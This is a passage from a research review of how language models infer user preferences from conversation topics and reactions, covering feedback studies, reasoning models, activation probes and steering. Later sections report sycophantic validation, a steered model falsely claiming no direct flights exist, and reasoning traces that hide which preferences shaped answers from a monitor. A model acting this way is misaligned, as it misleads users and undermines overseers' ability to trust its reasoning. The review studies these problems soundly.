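*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports a much larger benefit from reactions. The researchers took 1,000 real cases of negative feedback and had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, revise the answers with and without seeing the feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the user's problem. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 70% of the problems without the feedback and 89% with it. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 26% and 53%.

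These figures are approximate. When a person checked a sample of the judge's decisions on real conversations, agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance. The test also favors revisions made with the feedback, because it measures whether they address that same feedback.

A second experiment is more reliable, with an agreement of 0.81. The researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, so they knew exactly what was wrong. Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. On a smaller set of questions, telling the models only that there was a problem raised the rates by 3 and 10 points.

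The two studies seem to disagree because they used different sets of messages. Saito and colleagues included every message, most of which don't clearly judge the model's answer. The other study used only messages that a model had identified as negative feedback. So a clear complaint can add a lot of information to the rest of the conversation, but a typical next message adds little.

A complaint about taste should add even more information than a complaint about an error. Gemini could often find a mistake in code without help, but it can't learn that a user is vegan by rereading a pasta recipe. The study can't confirm this because the researchers removed the personal feedback.

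They offer an explanation for the disappointing results of Liu and colleagues. They had the judge compare revisions made with and without the feedback, giving it only the original question as context. In the real cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. A test that relies on such a judge will undervalue feedback. But this may not be the whole explanation. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the scoring model was given the user's complaint, yet it preferred the answer that took the complaint into account only 48% of the time.

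### Accepted and rejected proposals

A yes or no to a specific proposal is among the clearest reactions a user can give. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respect these decisions, using 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, databases and software tool use. A simulated user reveals each task over several messages.

In one version of the test, the user suggests changing a requirement and then either accepts or rejects the change. For example, a user buying four bags considers buying two. The correct total is $150 if they accept the change and $300 if they reject it. In another version, the user asks two clarifying questions that change nothing.

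| What happens in the conversation | Average accuracy of eight models |
|---|---|
| The user only states the task | 55.4% |
| The user also asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8 points, though it should have no effect. Accuracy fell about half as much with the clarifying questions, so that part of the drop may come from the extra conversation. But the length of the conversation can't explain the whole drop, because adding a rejected proposal still lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2% when the user put the whole task in a single message.

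Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved in the plain version but failed after a rejection. Across ten models, 60% of these wrong answers contained the rejected content, such as a total for two bags. They conclude that models tend to treat whatever a user has mentioned as still in effect. Repeated rejections made this worse. In a test with four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, while the same number of clarifications lowered it by 8.

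The effect of a rejection varied by task. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better after a rejection than in the plain version on the tasks with software tools (54% against 51%), but its accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 88% to 81%.

These tasks are about requirements, which either apply or don't. Preferences are less clear-cut, but the same mistake could easily lead a model to misjudge them. Someone who considers a jazz club for their birthday and then decides against it has mentioned jazz clubs twice. A model that uses the mentions but misses the decision will infer an interest in jazz, just as if it had only counted topics.

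### Why reactions help in some tasks only

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, found that the value of reactions depends heavily on the task. They trained two customer service agents, based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with simulated customers. The standard method rewards the agent only if it has solved the customer's problem by the end, while theirs also gives credit for each step based on the customer's next reaction. The reaction counts as progress if the customer confirms a solution or provides information the agent requested, and as friction if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind.

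The reactions raised average success across nine sets of tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. Most of the gain came from telephone and internet support tasks. On one set of these tasks, the larger model improved from 26% to 84%. On a set of retail tasks, it fell from 69% to 62%.

To check that the content of the reactions mattered, the researchers repeated the training of the smaller model with altered reactions. The model averaged 39.4% with the true reactions, 33.9% with each reaction credited to the wrong step, and 32.7% with reactions made positive or negative at random. The last two averages are slightly below the 34.7% that the agent reached without reactions.

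Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the customer can observe. In telephone support, customers carry out many of the steps on their own device and report whether each one worked, so their next message is direct evidence about the agent's last instruction. In other tasks, much of the progress happens in databases and policy checks that the customer never sees, so the customer may reply cheerfully after a serious error. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Their simulated customers also labeled their own reactions, so the agent's training didn't depend on interpreting what customers wrote, and real reactions would be noisier.

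The same reasoning suggests that immediate reactions reveal more about users' preferences for the style of an answer than about their preferences for the things it recommends. Users can judge at once whether an answer is too long, too formal or full of bullet points, but they can't judge a restaurant until they have eaten there, or a saw until they have used it. "Great, thanks" after a restaurant recommendation is mainly evidence that the suggestion sounded good. A reaction after the meal would be more useful, but the user may not return to the conversation to give one.

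### Missing a reaction and failing to learn from it

A model can fail to learn a preference from a user's reaction either by missing the reaction or by responding to it without inferring anything about the user.

Suppose a student asks about dovetail joints and replies "shorter" to a long answer. A model that shortens the answer has detected the reaction. If the student also asks for shorter versions of the next two answers, and the model still begins every new subject at full length, it has corrected each answer without learning that the student generally prefers short ones.

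Fairly direct evidence shows that models miss users' reactions to their answers. GPT-4o-mini overlooked most of the feedback in real chats, GPT-5.1 ranked dissatisfied messages only slightly better than chance, and stronger models misread users' private reactions in *ThoughtTrace*. In many of these cases, though, the user's message contained little sign of a reaction.

There is less evidence about models failing to draw a conclusion from a user's reaction. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a model that sees a follow-up such as a clarification or an error report can often respond by immediately correcting its mistake or coming closer to what the user wants. The model has to understand the follow-up to do this, but it doesn't have to remember anything about the user.

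Guo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Models gave worse answers when preferences were implicit, even though people found the same preferences easy to infer from the relevant passages. The drop was largest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other models may have dropped less because they seldom used preferences in free-form answers even when users had stated them. But these scores don't show whether a model failed to infer a preference or inferred it and didn't follow it.

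A researcher could distinguish the two failures by asking a model how the user in a conversation felt about each answer and what that user likes in general. If the model gets the first question right and the second wrong, it detected the reactions but didn't infer the user's general preferences from them. None of the studies above included both questions, so it isn't clear which failure is more common.

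Missing a user's reaction and failing to learn from it need different remedies. A model that misses reactions needs to read messages better or ask the user. If it detects reactions but learns nothing from them, it needs to look for what the reactions to several answers have in common.

The model should also sometimes infer no preference, since a student who asks once for a shorter answer may only be in a hurry. As with repeated questions about a topic, the evidence is much stronger if the student makes the same request on separate days and about different subjects.

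## Whether extended reasoning shifts models from topics to reactions

A model that reasons before it answers could notice that all of the student's jazz questions came from one assignment, and give more weight to the student's delight about dovetail joints. Nobody knows yet how often models do this. No published experiment appears to have compared instruct models with reasoning models, or one model with thinking on and off, on dialogues where the user's topics and reactions suggest different preferences.

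The evidence is therefore indirect. It suggests that a reasoning model may draw more on what the user said in earlier conversations, including their reactions, and less on the current request. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models good at judging which reactions matter.

Jiang and colleagues found reasoning models among the best on PersonaMem-v2, but overall scores don't show whether reasoning shifts models from topics to reactions, since making better use of either could raise a model's score. The kinds of mistakes models make are more informative, and one study examined them.

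### CUPID

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer preferences that users reveal only through their feedback on answers, so a model must use those reactions to do well.

Each preference applies in one context, such as working with a particular person or tool. In one example, a researcher asks for help with a paper. The researcher wants to focus on classical methods when the collaborator is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, but wants to embrace computational methods when it is Dr. Park, who favors them.

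CUPID has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations between an assistant and a user simulated by a language model. The user opens each conversation with a request that names the context, then scores every answer from 1 to 10 against a hidden preference and writes feedback that hints at what is wrong. The conversation ends when an answer scores 10. After the eight conversations, the user makes a new request in a familiar context, and the tested model has to infer which preference applies. Human annotators checked that the feedback revealed the preference and that the new request didn't, and the researchers revised about 9% of the histories.

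A third of the histories only repeat a context and the user's preference in it. Another third also include a different context where the user has the opposite preference, as with Dr. Park. In the rest, the user's preference in the same context reverses over time.

GPT-4o scored each inference by breaking it and the true preference into separate points and counting how many matched, with half credit for partial matches. The last column shows the F1 score when the models saw only the conversations that shared the relevant preference.

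| Model | Reasoning model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 49.1% | 64.6% | 55.8% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 42.0% | 59.5% | 49.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | No | 40.1% | 63.5% | 49.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 40.9% | 56.9% | 47.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 37.8% | 53.7% | 44.4% | 66.8% |
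| GPT-4o | No | 36.6% | 52.1% | 43.0% | 65.8% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 33.6% | 47.9% | 39.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 32.8% | 44.9% | 37.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 30.2% | 45.1% | 36.2% | 66.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 26.9% | 30.7% | 28.6% | 52.5% |

No model exceeded 65% recall or 50% precision, and precision that low means at least half of what each model inferred was wrong or irrelevant. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

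Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves performance, because the two best models were reasoning models. (They count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one, though it can also answer without extended reasoning.) The four reasoning models had an average F1 of 47%, against 40% for the other six. But the advantage wasn't consistent: DeepSeek-R1 only just beat Gemini 2.0 Pro, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8 points, but it is also the newer model, and the models in the other two pairs also differ in more than reasoning.

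All the models improved a great deal when they saw only the relevant conversations, most by 20 to 30 points. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out which earlier feedback applied to the new request. But precision stayed below 70%, so even with the right conversations, the models added details that weren't part of the user's preference.

The models also favored recent conversations, scoring higher when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history. This probably explains why most models, to the researchers' surprise, did best when the user's preference had changed. In those histories the current preference always comes after the old one, so a model that just relies on the latest feedback will often be right without detecting the change. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the only models that did worse on these histories than on the ones that repeat a preference.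 They may have depended less on recency, but the other two reasoning models showed the same pattern as the rest.

Kim and colleagues also had the models answer the new request and scored from 1 to 10 how well each answer satisfied the preference. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 7.7. When told the true preference, nine of the ten models scored between 8.7 and 9.7, so their main problem was inferring the preference, not following it.

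### How DeepSeek-R1 and Llama went wrong

The researchers read 50 of the worst inferences from DeepSeek-R1 and 50 from Llama 3.1 405B. All had an F1 below 20%, roughly the bottom quarter.

| Main error | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Took the preference from an irrelevant context | 86% | 40% |
| Relied on the new request or common sense | 10% | 50% |
| Was too vague | 2% | 6% |
| Had no clear evidence for the preference | 2% | 4% |

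Suppose the researcher's new request mentions Dr. Chen. A model that relies only on the request might infer a preference for clear academic prose, which is a safe guess about almost anyone writing a paper. A model that uses the wrong conversation might infer a preference for computational methods, which the researcher has only when working with Dr. Park.

Half of Llama's errors were of the first kind, and most of DeepSeek-R1's were of the second. When DeepSeek-R1 failed, it had usually looked through the earlier conversations and picked up the wrong preference. This is the best available evidence that a reasoning model relies less on the current request and more on what users have said about earlier answers.

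CUPID also shows why reactions alone aren't enough. A model needs the feedback to learn what the user prefers, and the subject of the conversation to learn when that preference applies. A model that attended only to reactions would know that the researcher likes both classical and computational methods, but not which to suggest for the paper with Dr. Chen. Similarly, the student's delight is evidence about woodworking only because it followed an answer about woodworking.

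The comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because DeepSeek-R1 and Llama also differ in size, design and training data. The percentages are also approximate, since they are based on 50 errors from each model.

Another problem is that the percentages are shares of failures, not of all answers. Of every 100 Llama failures, 40 come from an irrelevant context and 50 from relying on the request. If Llama stopped making 45 of those 50 errors and nothing else changed, 55 failures would remain, and 73% of them would come from an irrelevant context. So DeepSeek-R1 may not choose the wrong conversation much more often than Llama does, and its higher percentage may instead reflect fewer errors from relying on the request.

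DeepSeek-R1's overall results fit this reading. Its F1 was 13 points higher than Llama's with the full history but only 4 points higher with the relevant conversations alone. So DeepSeek-R1 was better at handling a mixture of relevant and irrelevant conversations, even though most of its remaining failures came from confusing the two. Given only the relevant conversations, the two models were almost equally good at inferring a preference from the feedback.

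CUPID also doesn't test cases like the jazz example, where topics and reactions point to different preferences. The new request gives no hint of the hidden preference, so a model that relies on that request falls back on common sense. This differs from inferring that someone likes jazz because they have asked about it three times.

### Prompting a model to infer in steps

CUPID compares whole models, whereas *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the steps a model takes before it answers. Its test has 1,000 items, in which a model must use facts about a user, such as age, profession, health or interests, that the user has only hinted at. The paper uses prompts for five procedures, or pathways.

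| Pathway | What the model does before answering |
|---|---|
| DirectResponse | Nothing |
| FullAttributes | Infers everything it can about the user |
| TaskRelated | Infers only the facts relevant to the request |
| AttributeFilter | Infers everything it can, then selects the relevant facts |
| TypeGuided | Decides which types of fact are relevant, then infers those |

On average across six models, TypeGuided worked best, followed closely by TaskRelated. Even the stronger models did clearly worse when they answered directly, though their results varied less across the other pathways. Peng and colleagues think the best pathways work because they limit the model to relevant facts.

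For the researcher's paper, a model following TypeGuided would first decide that the collaborator matters, then look for feedback in conversations about that collaborator. This might prevent many of the errors that DeepSeek-R1 made in CUPID, but the two studies used different tasks, so this would have to be tested directly.

The histories in IP-Dialog consist of separate exchanges, each with one user message and one assistant message. They contain no user reactions, so a model can learn only from what users ask about and mention. The benefit of working in steps therefore can't come from a shift towards reactions. If a reasoning model infers preferences better, its improvement could also come from something other than such a shift.

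The one reasoning model in the study, o1-mini, had no clear advantage. Averaged over ten tasks and all five pathways, it scored 46.5, against 49.6 for GPT-4o and 49.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the task of inferring preferences, it scored 65.7, between GPT-4o's 64.3 and Claude's 67.7. But in four of the five pathways, every model wrote out its inferences first, so the instruct models were also reasoning in their answers, which would shrink any advantage from extended reasoning.

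### The same people, with thinking on and off

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of extended reasoning. Three models received a person's answers to a long German survey and predicted that person's answers to other questions, both with and without thinking. The study covered 500 people and 183 questions, with up to 766 other answers as evidence.

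Accuracy measured how close the predictions were to the real answers, and correlation measured how well a model predicted who would score higher than whom on the same question. A model can be fairly accurate without knowing anything about a person. Without any personal information, Qwen 3 reached 65% to 66% accuracy just by giving likely answers, compared with 76% with all the available information. Its correlation without personal information was zero because it gave everyone the same answer.

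| Model | Change in correlation with thinking | Time per prediction with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | +0.073 | 21 times as long |
| Gemma 4 | +0.036 | 5 times as long |
| Ministral 3 | −0.015 (not significant) | 3 times as long |

Thinking made two of the three models somewhat better at telling people apart, but average accuracy changed by less than 2 points for every model. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that thinking helps a model weigh conflicting clues about a person, as the jazz example requires, but they didn't test this explanation.

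The detailed results offer some support for this idea. When the models knew only basic facts about a person, such as age and occupation, thinking raised Qwen 3's correlation by about 0.03 and didn't raise Gemma 4's. When they also had the person's other survey answers, thinking raised it by 0.07 to 0.10 for Qwen 3 and 0.03 to 0.06 for Gemma 4. So thinking seems to have helped these two models use evidence about the individual, but to have helped little when they were guessing from basic facts. Ministral 3 didn't show this pattern.

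Only Gemma 4 used the same weights with and without thinking. For Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, the comparison was between separately trained thinking and non-thinking versions, so differences in training may explain part of the change. This could be one reason the gain was twice as large for Qwen 3 as for Gemma 4.

The study also provides little evidence about conversation. A survey answer is a direct statement, and many of the questions were about work, housing or family circumstances rather than preferences. The models never had to infer whether someone asked about a subject out of interest or for an assignment, or what "ok, next" meant.

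### Other comparisons

Other studies show no general advantage for reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe, want or feel. The reasoning models did better on one test, but worse in every pair on a second and in most pairs on a third. Preference inference is a kind of theory of mind, so there is little reason to expect reasoning to improve it automatically.

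*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B on a range of tasks based on long conversations, with thinking on and off. Average scores rose slightly with thinking on. Both models improved markedly in mathematics, safety and remembering what people had said, but not on PersonaMem, an earlier version of PersonaMem-v2. Both got worse at following precise instructions, and Qwen's score fell from 67 to 51. The models could also write longer outputs with thinking on, so thinking alone may not explain these changes.

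Several studies measure how well an answer suits a user, so their results depend on following preferences as well as inferring them. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than the instruct version of the same size. In *MIRROR* (2026), turning on thinking had no consistent effect when Qwen3 models wrote abstracts, reviews and other texts for particular people.

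*Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) reports that reasoning models did worse than general-purpose ones on personalization tasks, especially when they had to use a lot of retrieved information about the user. The paper attributes this partly to inefficient use of that information, which is similar to what Kim and colleagues saw when DeepSeek-R1 searched the history but used the wrong part. Poorly formatted answers also lowered the scores, according to the paper, so a low score doesn't always mean that a reasoning model misunderstood the user.

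### Why reasoning might help

Where reasoning models do infer preferences better, there are at least three possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that reasoning models reread more of the evidence. A model may repeat parts of the conversation while reasoning, so an early reaction appears again just before the answer. If so, reasoning should help most when the history is long and the important reaction came early. The shrinking gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama fits this explanation, as do the improvements in remembering conversations in *UniDial-EvalKit*.

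Kim and colleagues also had each model summarize every earlier conversation, then infer the preference from its summaries. This raised Mistral 7B's score by 13 points and brought other weak models closer to the strong ones, but it slightly lowered the reasoning models' scores. Perhaps the reasoning models were already reviewing the conversations, so summarizing only lost detail. The improvement came mostly from higher recall, while precision stayed low, so summarizing helped models find preferences but not choose among them.

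Another possible reason is that reasoning models compare alternative explanations. A model might check whether the student would have written the same three questions and flat replies without liking jazz. This amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio, as in *Where and What*. If this is how reasoning helps, it should help even in a short conversation, as long as the evidence conflicts.

In the restaurant tests by Gelpí and colleagues, GPT-4o did much better when it considered each hypothesis separately, but it was an instruct model following a detailed procedure. A reasoning model may not compare hypotheses unless told to, and could instead use its reasoning to justify its first guess.

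The last possibility is that these models are stronger overall. They are often newer or have had more training, and may infer preferences better even without reasoning first. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) makes this plausible by showing that a reasoning model's good results don't always depend on its reasoning. On standard reasoning tasks, models that skipped their usual thinking did as well as or better than the same models with thinking, as long as they could make several attempts, and they produced far less text. The study didn't test preference inference.

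### How to tell the explanations apart

A suitable experiment would use the crossed design, in which users ask about a subject often or rarely and react warmly or coldly. Each model would estimate how interested the user is in the subject under several conditions.

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reasoning model, thinking off | How well the model does without extended reasoning |
| Same model, thinking on | What extended reasoning adds |
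| Thinking off, conversation repeated before the question | Whether rereading alone has the same benefit |
| Thinking off, with instructions to judge how likely each message would be from a user who likes the subject and from one who doesn't | Whether comparing alternatives has the same benefit |
| Instruct model from the same family | Whether the reasoning model is better even with thinking off |

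If repeating the conversation helped as much as thinking, rereading would be the likely explanation for the gain. If only the instructions to compare alternatives helped as much, the comparison would explain it. If the reasoning model did equally well with thinking on and off, but better than the instruct model, its advantage would come from its training. More than one explanation could be partly right, and each condition would then produce some of the gain.

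The repeated text should include the whole conversation, because listing only the user's reactions would reveal that they matter, which the model is supposed to work out itself. The experiment should also use both short and long conversations, since rereading will probably help much more with long ones.

In a shift from topics to reactions, the topic effect would fall as the reaction effect rose. A better overall score wouldn't be enough to show this. Suppose that, with thinking off, a model has a topic effect of 0.4 and a reaction effect of 0.2, like the model in the earlier illustration. If thinking raised these to 0.5 and 0.4, the model would be responding more strongly to both kinds of evidence. A shift would instead change them to, for example, 0.2 and 0.5, which would also bring the model closer to the ideal observer in that illustration.

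Alongside these effects, researchers could report a simpler count of how often the model names each subject as the user's favorite in conversations like the student's, where the user asks most about one subject but reacts most warmly to another. Comparing the counts with thinking on and off would show how many inferences moved from the topic to the reaction.

The amount of text also needs to be similar, or reasoning might help only because the model gets to write more. *PairPref* (2026) proposes a control like this for a related question, whether a known preference applies to a request. It would compare direct answers, general step-by-step reasoning and an explicit check of whether the preference applies, with similar length limits for all three. Researchers could also have the model write the same amount of irrelevant text before it gives its estimate.

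Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often wrote out their reasoning anyway, most often for open-ended questions and least often for yes-or-no ones. If this happened in the experiment, the results with thinking on and off would look more alike than they should. Asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the student likes jazz, would reduce the problem. The probability the model assigns to "yes" could then serve as its estimate.

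A reasoning trace can leave out what influenced the answer, so reading it may not show which evidence the model used. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), one monitoring model had only limited success at detecting whether a user's preferences had shaped an answer, even when it could read both the trace and the answer. Changing the evidence and measuring the effect on the model's estimate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the trace.

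## What activations and reasoning traces show about the evidence used

Two models could both conclude that the student likes woodworking, one because of the delighted reply and the other because woodworking was the last subject in the conversation. Their answers would look the same, but researchers can tell the models apart by examining their internal activations or reading their reasoning traces.

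### How a linear probe works

A linear probe estimates something about the user from a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers. Every layer of the model produces one such list, x, for each word or piece of a word. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x)

Here w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

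To train a probe, researchers run the model on conversations with users whose traits they know, then adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities match those traits. They test it on conversations they held back. High accuracy means the activations contain information about the trait, but not that the model uses it. To check whether it does, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of w to the activations while it writes its answer. This pushes the activations toward one trait, and the researchers see whether the answer changes.

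Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did both with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model. They used language models to generate 13,900 conversations with simulated users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, and trained the probes on the activations at that point. The best probes identified these attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

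Steering used separate probes trained on the end of the user's last message. The model answered 30 questions per trait, each under two opposite settings such as adolescent and older adult, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the settings. GPT-4 succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The original probes were slightly better at reading the traits but less effective for steering, with GPT-4 succeeding 80% to 93% of the time.

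In one case, a user asked how to get to Hawaii, and the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar representations of users in several other open models.

### What a probe responds to

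Nearly all of this research is about demographic traits. Tsvilodub and colleagues, however, estimated simulated travelers' flight preferences from activations. Other studies include things users like, but as evidence of who the users are.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on prompts in which users stated their gender, race and wealth. Each prompt also described someone else with a different trait, such as a poor user's rich neighbor, so the probes had to learn to distinguish the user's traits from the other person's. They then tested the probes on prompts in which users mentioned only a sport, a food, a kind of music or a similar detail. About 80% of the time, the probes for GPT-OSS 20B ranked pairs of these items by gender and race the same way as people in a US survey.

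These associations can affect advice. GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male of two jobs 83% of the time when its memory showed that the user liked sports associated with men, and less often when the sports were associated with women. Yet it refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

The forum post *What gives you away* measured which details of a message affect the probes' estimates. It changed one feature at a time in 48 everyday messages to Llama-3.2-3B, producing 520 pairs. Adding an emoji moved the gender estimate more than any other edit, and changed it from male to female in 15% of the relevant pairs. Switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

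Some results suggest that the probes respond partly to words in the message rather than to the user. One probe rated a message containing "My husband and I" as 97% likely to come from a man, compared with 94% for a neutral question. A probe for the user's mood only partly distinguished that mood from the emotional tone of the conversation.

A probe for liking jazz could easily have the same problem and detect only that the conversation is about jazz. To prevent this, researchers could train it on conversations in which half of the users who ask about jazz don't like it. They could then replace a user's "ok, next" with praise and change nothing else. If the probe's estimate rose, that would show that the activations contain information about the user's reaction as well as the topic. None of these studies ran such a test.

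### When the user changes

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* examined how quickly a probe's estimate of the user's age changes when someone of a different age takes over the conversation. It used Llama-3.2-3B and 96 generated conversations, each with two messages from one person followed by three from another. In half of them, the change was announced, for example by a mother taking over from her son. In the rest, the change was unannounced, so a child might ask about a teddy bear and the next message might request a memo about project deadlines.

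The probe switched to the new age group almost immediately when the conversation announced the change. Without an announcement, it took up to two turns on average, depending on the age group. These averages count only the turns until the probe first predicted the new age group, so they don't show whether the prediction lasted. A probe that responded mainly to the latest message would also seem to update quickly.

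Models shouldn't always update their estimates of a user's preferences quickly. If a student asks one question about tax law after weeks of enthusiasm for woodworking, an ideal observer would hardly change its estimate of the student's interest in woodworking.

The model was much worse at stating the user's age than the probe was at detecting it. When asked, it usually answered "child", whatever the user's age group. Steering it toward the correct age group made its answers more accurate. This small model's activations therefore contained information that it didn't reliably use when asked directly.

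### True traits, assumptions and stated assumptions

A probe trained on users' true traits learns to predict those traits, but the model may have assumed something false. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared their results with the model's "revealed belief", meaning the assumption implied by its later answers. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. Similarly, if a researcher asked for a gift idea at the end of the student's conversation and the model recommended a record player, that would suggest it had assumed that the student likes jazz.

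Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as which nationality the model has inferred for the user. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with real conversations from the PRISM dataset. The decoder's estimate of gender matched the revealed belief 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders did.

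When asked directly, the model gave the actual gender 56% of the time. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while direct questions got the correct answer only 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the format. Models may avoid guessing gender because it is a sensitive subject, so a direct question about hobbies might reveal more of what the model has inferred.

A decoder that used only a middle layer identified traits about as well as one that used every layer, but steering with it changed the model's behavior much less.

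Revealed beliefs are difficult to measure because the question can determine the answer. When asked for a story about the user, the Llama models almost always made the main character a woman. For the real conversations, the researchers found suitable questions only for gender, and only for the smaller model.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what the user wanted from an answer. This is closer to a preference than age or gender, though it concerns a single request. In one version, the model described three kinds of person the user might be and gave each a probability. In another, it scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1, for example that the user was seeking information or emotional support. On forum posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, the phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's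 descriptions.

The researchers then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. Steering the models toward assumptions such as validation-seeking made their answers more validating, and steering them toward information-seeking made their answers less validating. The stated assumptions therefore correspond to something in the activations that can affect answers.

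A stated assumption still isn't necessarily a reliable record of what the model had assumed. Some of the probes used Llama's activations to predict assumptions stated by Gemini or GPT-4o, so their success doesn't show that Llama made the same assumptions. Asking for assumptions also sometimes made the next answer more sycophantic, so asking can change the behavior that the stated assumptions are meant to explain.

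Models' assumptions about users can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance. Participants thought the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time when the messages were addressed to another person, but expected that kind of support only 58% of the time when they imagined sending the same messages to an AI. The models still gave validation-seeking an average score above 0.72. Cheng and colleagues think this is because models learn from conversations between people. If so, the models have a prior for the wrong population.

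### Why a mention in the trace isn't proof

A reasoning trace may not show which evidence the model used, though reading it seems simpler than training a probe. For example, a model might reason that a student was delighted by the answer about dovetail joints and so probably likes woodworking. The student's delight may have had no influence on this conclusion, because the model might have named woodworking anyway as the most recent subject.

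A better test is to change the evidence and run the model again. If the student's delighted reply is replaced with "ok, next" and the model still names woodworking, the delight wasn't necessary for that answer, even if it appears in the trace. A switch to jazz would show that the delight mattered, even if it's missing from the trace. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers can vary by chance. The swap tests described earlier also change the evidence, but they move reactions between topics instead of replacing them.

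Rerunning the model shows whether the evidence affected the answer, but not whether the effect depended on the written reasoning. To test that, researchers have to edit the trace, for example by removing a step or adding a mistake, and see whether the answer changes.

To show which part of a user's history a system relies on, the test also has to change that part specifically. *PRIME* (2025), which describes a system for personalizing language models, replaced each user's whole history with someone else's. The system did best with the user's own history, less well with those of very different users, and worst with those of similar users. The very different histories may have done less harm because the system could make little use of a history unrelated to the request. These results show that the system depended on the user's history, but not whether it relied on the topics, the reactions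 or something else.

### How often traces acknowledge a preference

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning traces acknowledge the user preferences that the answers follow. The researchers gave 15 open models 5,000 prompts containing evidence of the user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative politics. In one, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees.

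The evidence was either a summary that stated the preference or raw material that implied it, such as emails or browsing history. It appeared, with the same wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which an assistant uses to retrieve information from another program.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the traces and answers separately. A trace counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, so merely mentioning the preference wasn't enough. The main measure was:

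U = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference. V is the share of those answers for which the decision appears in the trace. U is the share of all answers that follow the preference without the decision appearing in the trace, so U = F × (1 − V). For example, if F is 50% and V is 40%, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. In all 15 models, the decision appeared in traces less often when the preference was implicit, and less often when the preference came from a tool rather than a user message. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unstated use of the preference (U) was 3 to 21 points higher when the preference came from a tool, and on average about 5 points higher when it was implicit.

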